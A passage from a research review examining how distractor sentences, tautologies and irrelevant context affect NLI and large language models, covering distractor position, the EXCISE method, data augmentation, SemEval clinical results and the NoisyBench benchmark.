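| MedGemma-27B | 73.3 | 57.7 | 59.0 | 51.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 74.6 | 64.2 | 61.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 77.5 | 66.2 | 62.9 | 57.0 |

All nine models were least accurate with the distractor at the end, by 4.1 to 10.5 points compared with the other positions. Models did not consistently do worse with it at the start or in the middle. Moving the distractor away from the end left most of the accuracy loss in place. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, lost 21 points with the distractor at the end and 13 with it at the start.

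Text in the end position is also next to the question, so the harm may come from that and not from being last in the description. The choice of sentences could also exaggerate the harm at the end position, because the researchers chose each one for how badly it misled GPT-OSS-120B, presumably when placed there. This bias is probably limited, because none of the nine models is GPT-OSS-120B, but choosing a sentence separately for each position would be a fairer test.

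Wang and Bansal's model showed no such difference before retraining. This may be because it compares the question with the whole paragraph and reads text in both directions. The models in the medical test read from left to right, and a distractor at the end comes right before the question. However, the two experiments also use different questions and distractors, so this explanation is a guess.

### How EXCISE removes a distractor

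Hong and colleagues also tried to cancel the distractor's effect inside the model by blocking attention to it, so that the model could not use it when processing later words. Averaged over four models, this raised accuracy from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to the level without a distractor. When the added sentence pointed to the correct answer instead, blocking it gave an accuracy of 65.0%, as one would expect if the model was ignoring the sentence.

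Another approach was to switch off certain attention heads (separate parts of the attention mechanism) that earlier work had linked to distraction. This raised accuracy to 58.8% when the added sentence was misleading, but lowered it from 78.5% to 32.9% when the sentence pointed to the correct answer. The models had begun to avoid any option the sentence suggested, whether or not it was correct. On a test with only misleading sentences, the change would have looked like an improvement.

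In real use, nobody marks the distractor. The EXCISE method therefore looks for it in four steps:

1. The model answers the question, and the method records the margin m between the scores of its two highest-scoring options.
2. The method blocks each sentence of the description in turn and measures how far the margin falls, aᵢ = m − mᵢ. It selects the sentence with the largest fall, which is the one that most supports the current answer.
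3. It checks whether this sentence fits the rest of the case, using the score dᵢ = −(cᵢ − c̄)/σ. Here cᵢ is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the sentence and of the rest of the description, and c̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that similarity for the other sentences.
4. If dᵢ is above a threshold, the method blocks or nearly blocks the sentence and takes the new answer. Otherwise it keeps the original answer.

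The check for fit is necessary because the most influential sentence in a question without distractors is often a key symptom or test result. Always blocking that sentence lowered accuracy on such questions by 7.9 to 10.2 points across the three models in this experiment. With the check, accuracy on these questions fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points, and accuracy on the distractor questions rose by 16.7 to 22.8 points.

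The check relies on the model's internal representations because its stated judgement can be misleading. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B labelled the parrot a red herring but then used it as a clue. With the parrot sentence blocked, the model gave the correct answer.

Moving the distractor among the three positions changed EXCISE's accuracy by at most 3.2 points. Hong and colleagues compared EXCISE with a rule that always blocks the last sentence of the description. The rule gained 18.6 to 30.9 points when the distractor was last, but lost 4.9 to 9.1 points when the distractor was in the middle or at the start. These losses show how much Wang and Bansal's "ignore the last sentence" would hurt accuracy if a model followed it everywhere.

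EXCISE needs access to the model's internals and about 25 passes through the model for an average question. It also leaves descriptions of fewer than three sentences unchanged, so it would not change a typical SNLI premise, which is a single caption.

### Does the added text hide the evidence?

Text added before the evidence moves the evidence later in the input, and text added after it separates the evidence from the question. Either change could make a model miss the evidence, even if the added text isn't misleading.

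Hong and colleagues' blocking experiment can be used to check whether displacement causes the errors when a single sentence is added. A blocked distractor still takes up its place, so the rest of the description stays where the distractor pushed it, and any errors caused by displacement should remain. Adding the reported gains from blocking to the scores for distractors at the start gives 60.7% to 63.3% for three models, at most about one point below their accuracy without any distractor. The harm therefore came almost entirely from the sentence's content. But a distractor adds only 16 to 20 words, and larger additions might have a different effect.

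*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested larger additions on a 1.9-billion-parameter version of nanochat, a small language model. Each prompt combined a passage of about 200 words containing the answer with one, two or four irrelevant passages, and ended with the question. The table gives the percentage of SQuAD questions that nanochat answered correctly, as graded by another language model.

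| Place of the evidence | 1 distractor | 2 distractors | 4 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the question | 50.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 |
| Between distractors | – | 42.8 | 36.3 |
| Farthest from the question | 47.8 | 43.8 | 36.7 |

The model answered 55.1% of the questions correctly when given only the evidence, and 16.9% with no passage. Adding four distractors lowered accuracy by about 9 points when the evidence stayed next to the question, and by about 18 when the distractors came between them. The amount of text was the same in both cases, so the extra loss must come from the order.

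Gu and colleagues describe the results for evidence between distractors as a "lost in the middle" effect, a known tendency of language models to neglect the middle of a long input. The effect is small here, with the middle position at most 1 point worse than the farthest one on SQuAD and 1.6 points worse on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The difference between the near and far positions is much larger. This experiment and the medical one both suggest that text just before the question has the most influence, which helps when that text is the evidence and hurts when it is a distractor. However, Nanochat is a weak model, and the placement test used only one version of it.

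The evidence from natural documents is less clear. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) reports that the quality of language models' responses about long documents seemed to decline when the evidence came later in the document. The researchers did not move any text in this comparison, so the questions with late evidence may have been harder.

### The order of the two texts in a prompt

Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues report that prompt order matters in NLI itself, in their work on the clinical test set. Their model did best when the prompt gave the instructions first, then the summary of the trial report, then the statement. Placing the statement before the summary lowered F1 by 4 points on the development data, but with only 200 statements in that data, a few answers could produce such a difference. Moving the instructions to the end also affected the predictions, while repeating them at both ends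 worked as well as putting them only at the start.

This result comes from changing only the order of the two texts in the prompt, with no irrelevant text added. SOLAR, like most large language models, processes each word using only the words before it. When the statement comes last, the model can relate every word of it to the report. When the statement comes first, the model can use it to pick out the relevant parts of the report, but it has already processed the statement without the report.

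The two kinds of order can still affect each other. The hypothesis is next to the end of the premise if it comes last, and next to the start if it comes first. A placement test with only one prompt order cannot show whether a distractor is harmful because it ends the premise or because it is close to the hypothesis. Running the test in both orders would separate these explanations.

### Placement in NLI premises

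None of the main NLI stress tests moves the same distractor to different places in the same premise, although less well-known work may have done so. Aspillaga and colleagues came closest, by moving the tautologies between the premise and the hypothesis. The clinical test set puts definitions before some statements and after others, so comparing scores for the two groups could show whether position matters, provided that the groups are otherwise alike.

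*Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models* (2024) lists NLI among the tasks in which researchers have studied position bias. But the NLI work it describes concerns word overlap and clues in the wording of hypotheses, which do not depend on where a sentence appears.

When the premise is a single caption, an added sentence can only go before or after it. *DocNLI* (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021) allows more positions because its premises are whole documents. Its hypotheses range from one sentence to passages of hundreds of words. An experimenter could insert the same irrelevant sentence at several points in each document, keep the hypothesis fixed and record where the evidence is.

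Until someone does this, the training result is the safest to apply to NLI, because it depends on a regularity in the training examples and NLI models can exploit such regularities too, as the clues in SNLI hypotheses show. Anyone who trains an NLI model on distractors should therefore test it with distractors in places where the training data had none.

The finding that distractors do more harm at the end of a text is less certain to carry over to natural language inference. Each medical distractor suggests a particular wrong answer, which "true is true" does not. BERT also processes the premise and hypothesis in both directions, so the last sentence of the premise has no special role as the most recent text. The finding is more likely to apply to a language model prompted with a long premise containing misleading sentences, followed by the hypothesis.

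The position of the added text may not matter in systems that split the premise into segments, as Schuster and colleagues recommend when the premise is too long for the model. If each segment is one sentence and the system keeps the highest entailment score, sentence order has no effect because the model scores each sentence separately. An irrelevant sentence can then change the result only if the model wrongly scores it higher than the real evidence.

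## Does training on such examples remove the failure?

If an added phrase misleads a model because its training data contain nothing similar, the obvious remedy is data augmentation, which here means adding copies of training examples with irrelevant text attached and the original label kept. A model trained this way usually improves on the alteration it has seen. Researchers have to test it on additions that did not occur in training to find out whether it has learned to ignore irrelevant text in general.

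### One tautology in training, another in the test

Naik and colleagues ran this kind of test on two of their sentence encoders, the simple BiLSTM and Nie and Bansal's stack of recurrent networks. They copied every pair in the MultiNLI training set, added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis of each copy, and retrained both models on the originals and the copies. They then tested the models on ordinary pairs, pairs with the same phrase added, and pairs with a new tautology, "green is not red". The table gives percent accuracy on the matched pairs.

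| Model | Test pairs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Ordinary | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| BiLSTM | "false is not true" | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| BiLSTM | "green is not red" | not reported | 49.0 |
| Nie and Bansal | Ordinary | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| Nie and Bansal | "false is not true" | 39.5 | 49.3 |
| Nie and Bansal | "green is not red" | not reported | 49.9 |

After retraining, the familiar phrase lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy by only about one point, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs was unchanged. With the new tautology, the model was wrong about half the time. It had apparently learned to skip the particular words in the familiar phrase. It had not learned to skip clauses of that form in general, since both phrases have four words, the same grammar and the words "is not".

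This is unsurprising because each copy keeps its original label. The added clause therefore doesn't help predict the label, and the model can fit the copies by giving that one clause no weight. No training example requires the model to learn that the clause is true in every situation.

Naik and colleagues describe the BiLSTM as collapsing on the new tautology, but they give no score for that tautology before retraining. The 49.0% it scored after retraining is close to the 51.4% it scored on the old phrase before training on that phrase, so retraining may have left its accuracy on the new tautology about the same. Even so, training on hundreds of thousands of altered examples had not made the model reliable on a very similar phrase.

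The Nie and Bansal model's results are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, its performance fell on all the tests, but the tables show its score on the familiar phrase rising by almost 10 points. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 7.6 points. Its scores on the two tautologies are nearly equal, which could mean that it learned something more general than the BiLSTM did, or only that the retraining went badly and left a weaker model. We can't tell which, because the paper reports only one run and gives no score for "green is not red" from before the retraining.

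### Inoculation with a few examples

Naik and colleagues added as many altered pairs as there were originals. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* asks how far a very small number would go. Inoculation works in three steps:

1. Train a model on the original dataset, then measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the stress test. The difference is the performance gap.
2. Continue training the same model on a small sample of stress-test examples, up to 1,000. Stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the sample.
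3. Measure both accuracies again.

The paper distinguishes three outcomes:

| Outcome | Stress test | Original test | Suggested interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gap closes | Accuracy holds | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | Little change | Accuracy holds | The model has a more basic weakness |
| 3 | May or may not improve | Accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict in some way, such as different label proportions or different clues |

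The researchers tried this on ESIM and on the decomposable attention model, another network that compares the words of the two texts. Both models reached outcome 1 on the word overlap and negation tests. ESIM needed only 100 examples, equivalent to less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, to close more than 90% of the gap on each test, and it stayed accurate on ordinary pairs. The result is slightly inflated because the researchers tried several learning rates for each sample size and reported the one with the best stress-test score.

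They concluded that these two tests exploit gaps in the training data that are easy to fill, and do not show that the models cannot capture meaning. This agrees with Delbari and Pilehvar's later finding that BERT still encodes the information needed for the right label when a tautology is present. If the only problem is a misplaced boundary between labels, a few examples could be enough to move it.

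But the test used the same phrase as the inoculation. We would expect Outcome 1 whether a model learned to ignore irrelevant clauses in general or only "and true is true". The BiLSTM's failure on "green is not red" makes it more likely that the models learned to ignore only that phrase, although the BiLSTM was a different model with far more training.

Another result in the same paper suggests that closing the gap may not mean a model has learned the skill being tested. ESIM also closed its whole gap on a numerical reasoning test after 100 examples, which seemed too few for learning arithmetic. The researchers found that three simple rules could label 82% of that test correctly. For instance, 2,664 of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 2,532 of those were neutral. These rules are wrong for ordinary pairs, so ESIM's accuracy on the original test fell (outcome 3).

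A rule for skipping "and true is true" is just as narrow, but it doesn't lower accuracy on MultiNLI because ordinary pairs almost never contain the phrase. Testing on the original data can therefore detect a rule that conflicts with those data, but not one that is merely too specific.

The researchers also inoculated two reading comprehension models against Jia and Liang's misleading sentences, whose wording varies from one example to the next. After 400 examples, BiDAF had closed just over 60% of its performance gap, but its score on ordinary questions had fallen by 7%. QANet showed the same trend. The researchers suspect that the models exploited the distractor's fixed position, which Wang and Bansal prevented by placing it at random. Learning to ignore the last sentence also harms performance on ordinary paragraphs, whereas learning to ignore one tautology does not.

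### Why the premise test did not improve

On length mismatch, which adds the tautology to the premise five times, inoculation closed little or none of the gap for either model and did not affect accuracy on ordinary pairs. Under the paper's scheme, this is outcome 2, a more basic weakness. That seems too strong for ESIM, whose accuracy on length mismatch was only 2.5 points below its accuracy on ordinary pairs. In a sample of 1,000 altered pairs, the tautologies would cause a net increase of about 25 errors, which gives the model little to learn from.

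The logic of the two kinds of addition may explain the rest of the difference. On the hypothesis tests, a model seems to apply the rule that an unsupported claim makes a pair neutral. That rule is usually right, but a few examples can teach the model an exception for one phrase. The rule does not apply to a longer premise, so the few remaining errors there may have different causes that no single exception would fix.

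This also weakens the inoculation evidence that the two sides fail for separate reasons. The sentence encoders from 2018 would have been better models to test, since they lost 10 to 26 points on length mismatch. If they had still lost most of those points after training on 1,000 examples, the failure would look like a limit of models that compress a whole premise into one vector.

### Training on varied medical facts

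The clinical competition provides a more demanding experiment, because the added text differs from one statement to the next. Smilga and Alabiad (2024), in *TüDuo at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL, a language model with three billion parameters, on the 1,700 training statements and on altered copies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used four kinds of alteration:

- replacing words with synonyms
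- changing the syntax
- adding a true but random biomedical fact
- reversing the meaning, which changes the label from entailment to contradiction

In the example Smilga and Alabiad give of an added fact, a definition of lymphadenopathy comes before a claim about heart-related adverse events. They could reverse only the 850 entailed statements, because the reverse of a false claim need not be true. Generating all 5,950 altered copies took an hour and a half and cost $0.86. They trained the model on each kind of altered copy separately, then on all of them.

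| Training data | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.667 |
| With synonyms | 0.780 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| With changed syntax | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.698 |
| With random facts | 0.748 | 0.736 | 0.725 |
| With reversed meanings | 0.735 | 0.854 | 0.686 |
| With all four | 0.745 | 0.851 | 0.748 |

Random facts raised Consistency more than any other single alteration, but lowered both F1 and Faithfulness. Using all four alterations together gave the highest Consistency and nearly the highest Faithfulness, but lowered F1 by about three points. For the competition, Smilga and Alabiad also trained on the development data and altered copies of it, which raised F1 back to 0.760, with Faithfulness at 0.841 and Consistency at 0.752.

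The comparison is controlled, since every row uses the same model and training settings. The synonym, syntax and fact versions also have the same number of added examples, so the amount of data cannot explain the larger gain from facts. F1 is less certain because each version has only one score, measured on just 500 unaltered statements. Part of a three-point difference could be chance.

All three alterations that keep the label lowered Faithfulness. The model may have learned to treat similar statements alike because it repeatedly saw two similar statements with the same label. This is more likely than facts making the model too tolerant of material that the report does not support, since synonyms add no such material and lowered Faithfulness even more. Reversed meanings counteract this tendency to treat similar statements alike. They also make contradictions two-thirds of the training set,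 which encourages the model to answer "contradiction". That could also raise Faithfulness, because every statement used to calculate the score is a contradiction.

### How much of the gain came from the definitions?

The Consistency score can't show whether training on facts helped with the test's medical definitions, because those are only 1,500 of the 4,136 statements it covers. The organisers' program actually computed the score as accuracy on these statements, so the rise from 0.667 to 0.725 means about 240 more correct answers. Accuracy on the definitions rose by 16 points if all of those answers were on definitions, but by less than 6 if they were spread evenly across the statements.

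In the other rows, training on synonyms raised Consistency by 1.4 points and training on changed syntax raised it by 3.1, so some improvement seems to come from seeing any altered copies that keep their labels. Training on facts raised it by 5.8 points. If the excess over the other two is specific to definitions, it amounts to roughly 7 to 12 points of accuracy on them. Smilga and Alabiad could determine whether it is by counting the errors for each kind of alteration.

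In *Lisbon Computational Linguists at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Guimarães, Martins and Magalhães (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the original statements plus 2,020 paraphrases and negations, some of which they wrote or corrected by hand. None of the added examples had extra text attached.

| Test statements | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 of 500 | 19.8% |
| Paraphrase | 344 of 1,500 | 22.9% |
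| Contradiction rephrasing | 293 of 1,500 | 19.5% |
| Numerical paraphrase | 58 of 224 | 25.9% |
| Numerical contradiction | 24 of 276 | 8.7% |
| Definition added | 609 of 1,500 | 40.6% |

The model handled paraphrases almost as well as the original statements, but it got twice as many statements wrong when a definition was added. Training on some harmless alterations evidently did not teach it to handle them all. Its 59% accuracy on statements with definitions is in the same range as that of the two other teams that left the definitions in place and reported separate scores.

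The extra training's effect on definitions is unknown, because there is no such table for the model trained on the original statements alone. The extra training raised Consistency only from 0.69 to 0.72. Even if the whole gain had come from definitions, the error rate on them would have fallen from about 49% to 41%.

More examples did not help either. A version with 9,311 automatically generated paraphrases and negations scored lower on all three measures than the best version, which had far fewer. Guimarães and colleagues attribute the high error rate on definitions to the lack of such examples in training. That is plausible given the results with random facts, but they did not retrain the model to check. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it asks whether the trial data support the statement.

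Smilga and Alabiad's training examples kept their original labels after facts were added, even when the report did not mention those facts. Training therefore taught the model the competition's labelling convention as well as any skill at judging relevance, and part of the gain may come from learning that convention.

### When better scores come from a change in answering habits

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DKE-Research at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, also raised Consistency without adding irrelevant text to any training example. They fine-tuned two sizes of DeBERTa and added three kinds of data in turn: paraphrases and contradictions written by GPT-3.5, statements with a key term replaced by a related medical term, and multiple-choice questions about numbers. The table gives the test scores in percent.

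| Model and training data | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large, original data | 77.25 | 67.13 | 71.06 |
| plus paraphrases and contradictions | 75.52 | 78.24 | 74.01 |
| plus replaced terms | 75.05 | 78.59 | 74.42 |
| plus number questions | 74.09 | 79.98 | 74.54 |
| DeBERTa-base, original data | 62.53 | 57.75 | 59.33 |
| DeBERTa-base, all additions | 62.05 | 61.92 | 59.89 |

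Most of the large model's gain came from the paraphrases and contradictions. The smaller model gained about 4 points of Faithfulness and almost no Consistency. Wang and colleagues describe the fall in F1 as a small trade-off between robustness and performance on the original data, and suggest that noisy generated examples may have caused it.

Their figures for precision and recall point to a different cause. The test has 250 entailed and 250 contradicted original statements, and the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of statements only if the precision and recall columns are swapped. Read that way, they give the following counts for DeBERTa-large:

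| Original statements | Before the additions | After all additions |
|---|---|---|
| Times the model answered "entailment" | 273 | 217 |
| Entailed statements it got right | 202 of 250 | 173 of 250 |
| Contradicted statements it got right | 179 of 250 | 206 of 250 |
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 75.8% |

Accuracy on the original statements barely changed, but the model answered "contradiction" more often. This lowered F1 because the competition's F1 measures success on entailments only. The same shift would raise Faithfulness, which covers only contradictions.

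It would also raise Consistency, because contradictions make up 62% of the statements in that score. If the model's accuracy on entailments and contradictions had changed by the same amounts on those statements as on the original ones, Consistency would have risen by 2.2 points with no gain in robustness. It actually rose by 3.5 points, so some of the rise may reflect better robustness, but a large part probably reflects the proportions of the two labels in the test.

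The error counts from Guimarães and colleagues confirm that Faithfulness works this way. Their model made 151 errors on the 864 statements whose label had changed, an accuracy of 82.5%, and its official Faithfulness was 0.83. Any claim that augmentation improves Consistency or Faithfulness therefore needs separate results for entailed and contradicted statements.

### Comparing teams instead of training sets

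In their summary of the competition, Jullien and colleagues report much larger benefits from extra training data. Systems that used it outscored the others by 0.056 in F1, 0.132 in Faithfulness and 0.062 in Consistency. They take this as evidence that training on altered statements makes a model more reliable.

However, this comparison is between whole systems, which also differ in model and method. The teams that used extra data mostly chose recent models such as Mistral, Mixtral and SOLAR. Those that fine-tuned only on the competition's data included teams with BERT, BART and RoBERTa, among them Concordia, whose Faithfulness was 0.03. The extra data also varied widely, and included GPT-4's explanations and general NLI datasets as well as altered statements.

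Comparing systems built on the same model is fairer. Two teams fine-tuned DeBERTa without extra data and averaged 0.770 in F1, 0.775 in Faithfulness and 0.755 in Consistency. Two others, including Wang and colleagues, used DeBERTa with extra data and averaged 0.755, 0.735 and 0.740, so extra data shows no advantage among these systems. Four systems are too few to show that it did harm, especially as one of the teams without it combined several models, but they suggest that much of the overall difference came from the choice of model.

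Augmentation had helped little in the previous year's competition. *SemEval-2023 Task 7* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) describes one team that quadrupled its training set by translating statements into another language and back, replacing synonyms, and inserting, deleting and swapping words. Its F1 score was 0.662, slightly below the 0.667 for always answering "entailment". Another team collected 9,000 more trial reports for additional training and gained very little.

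These results are consistent with those from 2024. The 2023 test contained only unaltered statements, so it could not measure any gain in robustness to altered ones. In the 2024 experiments, most kinds of augmentation also left F1 on unaltered statements about the same or lowered it.

### Can anyone predict where augmentation will help?

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, propose that augmentation works best against alterations that a model can easily detect. They call this property learnability and measure it in three steps:

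1. Give every training example a random label, 0 or 1, so that its content no longer predicts the label.
2. Alter some of the examples labelled 1, for instance by adding typing errors, and leave all the others unchanged. The alteration is now the only clue to the label.
3. Train a model on these examples. Then take test examples labelled 1 and compare the model's accuracy on their altered and unaltered versions.

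Learnability is the difference between the two accuracies:

learnability = accuracy on altered examples − accuracy on the same examples unaltered

If the model has learned to spot the alteration, it labels the altered versions correctly and the unaltered ones wrongly. Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure with shares of altered examples ranging from 0.1% to 100% and combined the results into one score, which is high for an alteration that a model can learn from very few examples.

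One study tested four models on eight alterations, including doubling punctuation, shuffling words, and replacing letters with digits, in two sets of reviews and one set of question pairs. The more learnable an alteration was, the more it harmed a model that had not seen it in training, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. Adding altered examples to the training data also helped more when the alteration was more learnable, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.85.

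A model should easily learn to detect a fixed tautology, since three or four words identify it. The theory therefore predicts that the tautology will greatly reduce accuracy at first and that a little training will restore most of it, which is what happened to ESIM on the word overlap and negation tests. The length mismatch test fits the theory less well, because five repetitions of "and true is true" should be at least as easy to detect as one, yet they lowered ESIM's accuracy by only 2.5 points. The theory doesn't account for whether the text is added to the premise or the hypothesis, which makes a large difference in NLI.

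Zhang and colleagues did not test NLI or appended sentences, and they note that correlation does not establish a cause. They always tested the augmented models on the alteration used in training, so the gains don't show whether training helps with new alterations. If anything, learnability is a reason to expect poor transfer, because a model that can easily recognise a phrase can also easily learn an exception for that phrase alone.

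They suggest the opposite, making alterations harder for the model to detect by training it to represent the original and altered versions of a text in nearly the same way. This might generalize better than adding examples does, but a model could still learn to do it for only one phrase.

### Training for a test that teams have already seen

Several teams in the 2024 competition trained on alterations like those in the test, although the organisers had kept the test alterations secret. Guimarães and colleagues mention a practice set, released without labels, which by the organisers' count included 600 statements with added definitions. Any team could therefore see what the definitions looked like and imitate them.

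Jullien and colleagues recommend extra data, but they also warn that models trained on such imitations may not cope with entirely new alterations. We can't tell from the published results whether they are right. Smilga and Alabiad's facts are worded differently from the thesaurus definitions in the test, so their gain probably includes some transfer from one set of medical sentences to another. This transfer is broader than learning to skip one phrase, but much narrower than learning to ignore a remark about the weather or a paragraph from an unrelated trial.

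### Designing a fairer test

A fairer experiment would train a model on one kind of addition and then change one feature at a time. Suppose every training hypothesis ends with "and true is true", and one test premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history."

| Test | Example | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same phrase, same place | "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" | The training had no effect |
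| New wording | "The country's history has been turbulent and green is not red" | The model learned one phrase |
| New position | "True is true and the country's history has been turbulent" | The model relies on where the phrase occurs |
| Other text | "and true is true" at the end of the premise | The lesson applies only to hypotheses |
| Unaltered pair | "The country's history has been turbulent" | The training damaged ordinary performance |
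| Addition that matters | "The country's history has been turbulent and the museum opens at nine" | The model ignores whatever is added |

Every test needs scores from both before and after the training, which the "green is not red" experiment lacks. A second model should be trained on the same number of extra examples without added text, such as paraphrases, to separate the effect of distractors from the effect of more data. Separate scores for each label would show whether the model has shifted towards one answer in general, and several training runs would show how much the results vary by chance.

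The experiment should also test the effect of varied training examples. One version of the model could be trained on a single tautology and another on hundreds, placed at different positions in both the premise and the hypothesis. If only the second version handles new tautologies, earlier retraining failed because its examples were too narrow, not because of augmentation itself.

The last row of the table tests whether the model has merely learned to ignore everything after the final "and". Such a model would pass the new-wording test but answer "entailment" on this row, where the correct label is neutral.

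## Irrelevant text and recent large language models

BERT and similar models learned NLI from short sentence pairs that contained almost no irrelevant text, so a lack of training on such text could explain much of their failure on tautologies. Large language models learn from books, web pages and conversations, where much of the text has no bearing on what follows. Irrelevant text still affects them, which suggests that lack of training isn't the whole cause, although most of the evidence comes from arithmetic, question answering and factual recall rather than NLI.

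### One irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes 100 school arithmetic problems that at least one of its prompting methods could solve and adds one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

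The sentences came from templates that varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone related to a person in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the problem's numbers. This produced 58,052 altered problems. The researchers checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not affect the answers.

They tested two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5. Given one worked example with its reasoning written out, Codex solved 95 of the 100 original problems. But of the problems that the basic prompts could solve, no more than 18% were still solved whichever kind of sentence was added. This measure is strict because one wrong answer to any version of a problem counts as a failure, so a model could answer 95% of the altered problems correctly and still score zero.

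How much an added sentence lowered accuracy depended on whether it shared words with the original problem, but the size of the number in it made no notable difference. Accuracy improved when the prompt told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" or when the worked example itself contained an irrelevant sentence. Taking a majority vote over several sampled solutions also helped. With 20 samples, at least one solution was correct for 99.7% of the altered problems. The models could therefore reach the right answer to nearly every problem, but the added sentence made them less likely to. This measure would be of little use in NLI, because 20 random guesses among three labels would almost always include the correct one.

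Later models also lose accuracy on these problems. The table gives percentages from *The Intrusion Pathway*, which tested open-weight models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | How it answered | Original | With irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | At once | 45.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | At once | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | At once | 88.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | At once | 90.0 | 84.0 |
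| Llama-3.1-70B | At once | 57.8 | 40.8 |
| Mistral-7B | After reasoning | 66 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | After reasoning | 64 | 47 |

The three Qwen models lost 5 to 8 points, with no clear trend by size. Mistral lost 28 points when it wrote out its reasoning and 10 when it answered immediately.

### Random documents, old chats and near misses

A much broader test comes from Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*. They tested seven reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, draws on eleven datasets covering question answering with retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears alone and with three kinds of distractor:

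- a random document
- an unrelated chat history
- a hard negative, which is text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it

Each version has 2,766 examples. The table shows each model's average score without a distractor and the percentage of that score it lost with each kind of distractor.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
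|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | −9.0% | −19.6% | −38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | −25.3% | −17.9% | −34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | −15.1% | −23.8% | −30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | −7.6% | −19.3% | −35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | −15.2% | −16.1% | −40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | −22.6% | −20.4% | −43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | −64.2% | −29.2% | −80.6% |

The paper's reported loss of "up to 80%" is for the weakest model and depends on the type of average. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero pulls down sharply, and this model scored 0.8 on one tool-use dataset. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. Hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary average by 29%. These losses are still large, and even a random document lowered every model's average.

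The three retrieval datasets are the closest to claim checking, and their results vary widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost between 0.5 and 3 points on them when a random document was added. With hard negatives, it lost about 50 points on two of the datasets and under 2 on the third. On one dataset where Gemini lost 51 points, gpt-oss-120b lost fewer than 5. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a given model would do on a given retrieval task.

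A hard negative that states a false answer as fact is evidence against the correct answer. A model that relies on it makes a different mistake from one distracted by irrelevant text, such as a museum's opening hours. The filter described by Lee and colleagues removed distractors that helped with the problem. An NLI test would also need to check that the distractor left the correct label unchanged.

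Their claim that random text makes models misaligned calls for similar caution. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias, but the 60.5 comes from the hard negatives. A random document lowered the score only to 90.0. The unrelated chat histories support the claim better, since they lowered Gemini's scores on two other alignment datasets by 22 and 31 points.

Lee and colleagues then grouped the distractors by their similarity to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning seems to have been a response to text that looked relevant. Tautologies cause errors in a different way, since "true is true" shares no topic with the premise or hypothesis.

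On simple arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B's attention to the distractor was also much higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This comparison alone cannot show that the attention caused the errors, but blocking attention to a distractor in the medical experiments restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that such attention can cause errors. Giving models tools such as a search engine and a calculator raised their scores on questions without distractors but lowered their scores on questions with them.

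### Prompts, fine-tuning and rewards

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of remedy. One was a prompt designed to help models find and use information in long inputs. Another was context engineering, in which language models repeatedly revise the prompt or keep notes for later questions. The other two, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, need training data, so the researchers built a dataset called NoisyInstruct.

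Each NoisyInstruct example has a question and an answer, and may also have a distractor, a hint with useful information, or both. The questions come from a public NVIDIA training set. The random documents and chats come from different sources than those in NoisyBench, and the researchers checked that no examples overlapped. But they made the hard negatives the same way for both datasets, so the test measures transfer to new examples more than transfer to new kinds of distractor.

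In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and gets a reward when another language model judges the final answer correct. Lee and colleagues also tried adding a second reward, which they call RARE, for quoting or paraphrasing the useful information before answering. The table gives harmonic means over the eleven datasets.

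| Model | Distractor | No remedy | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Answer reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Document | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | about 45 |
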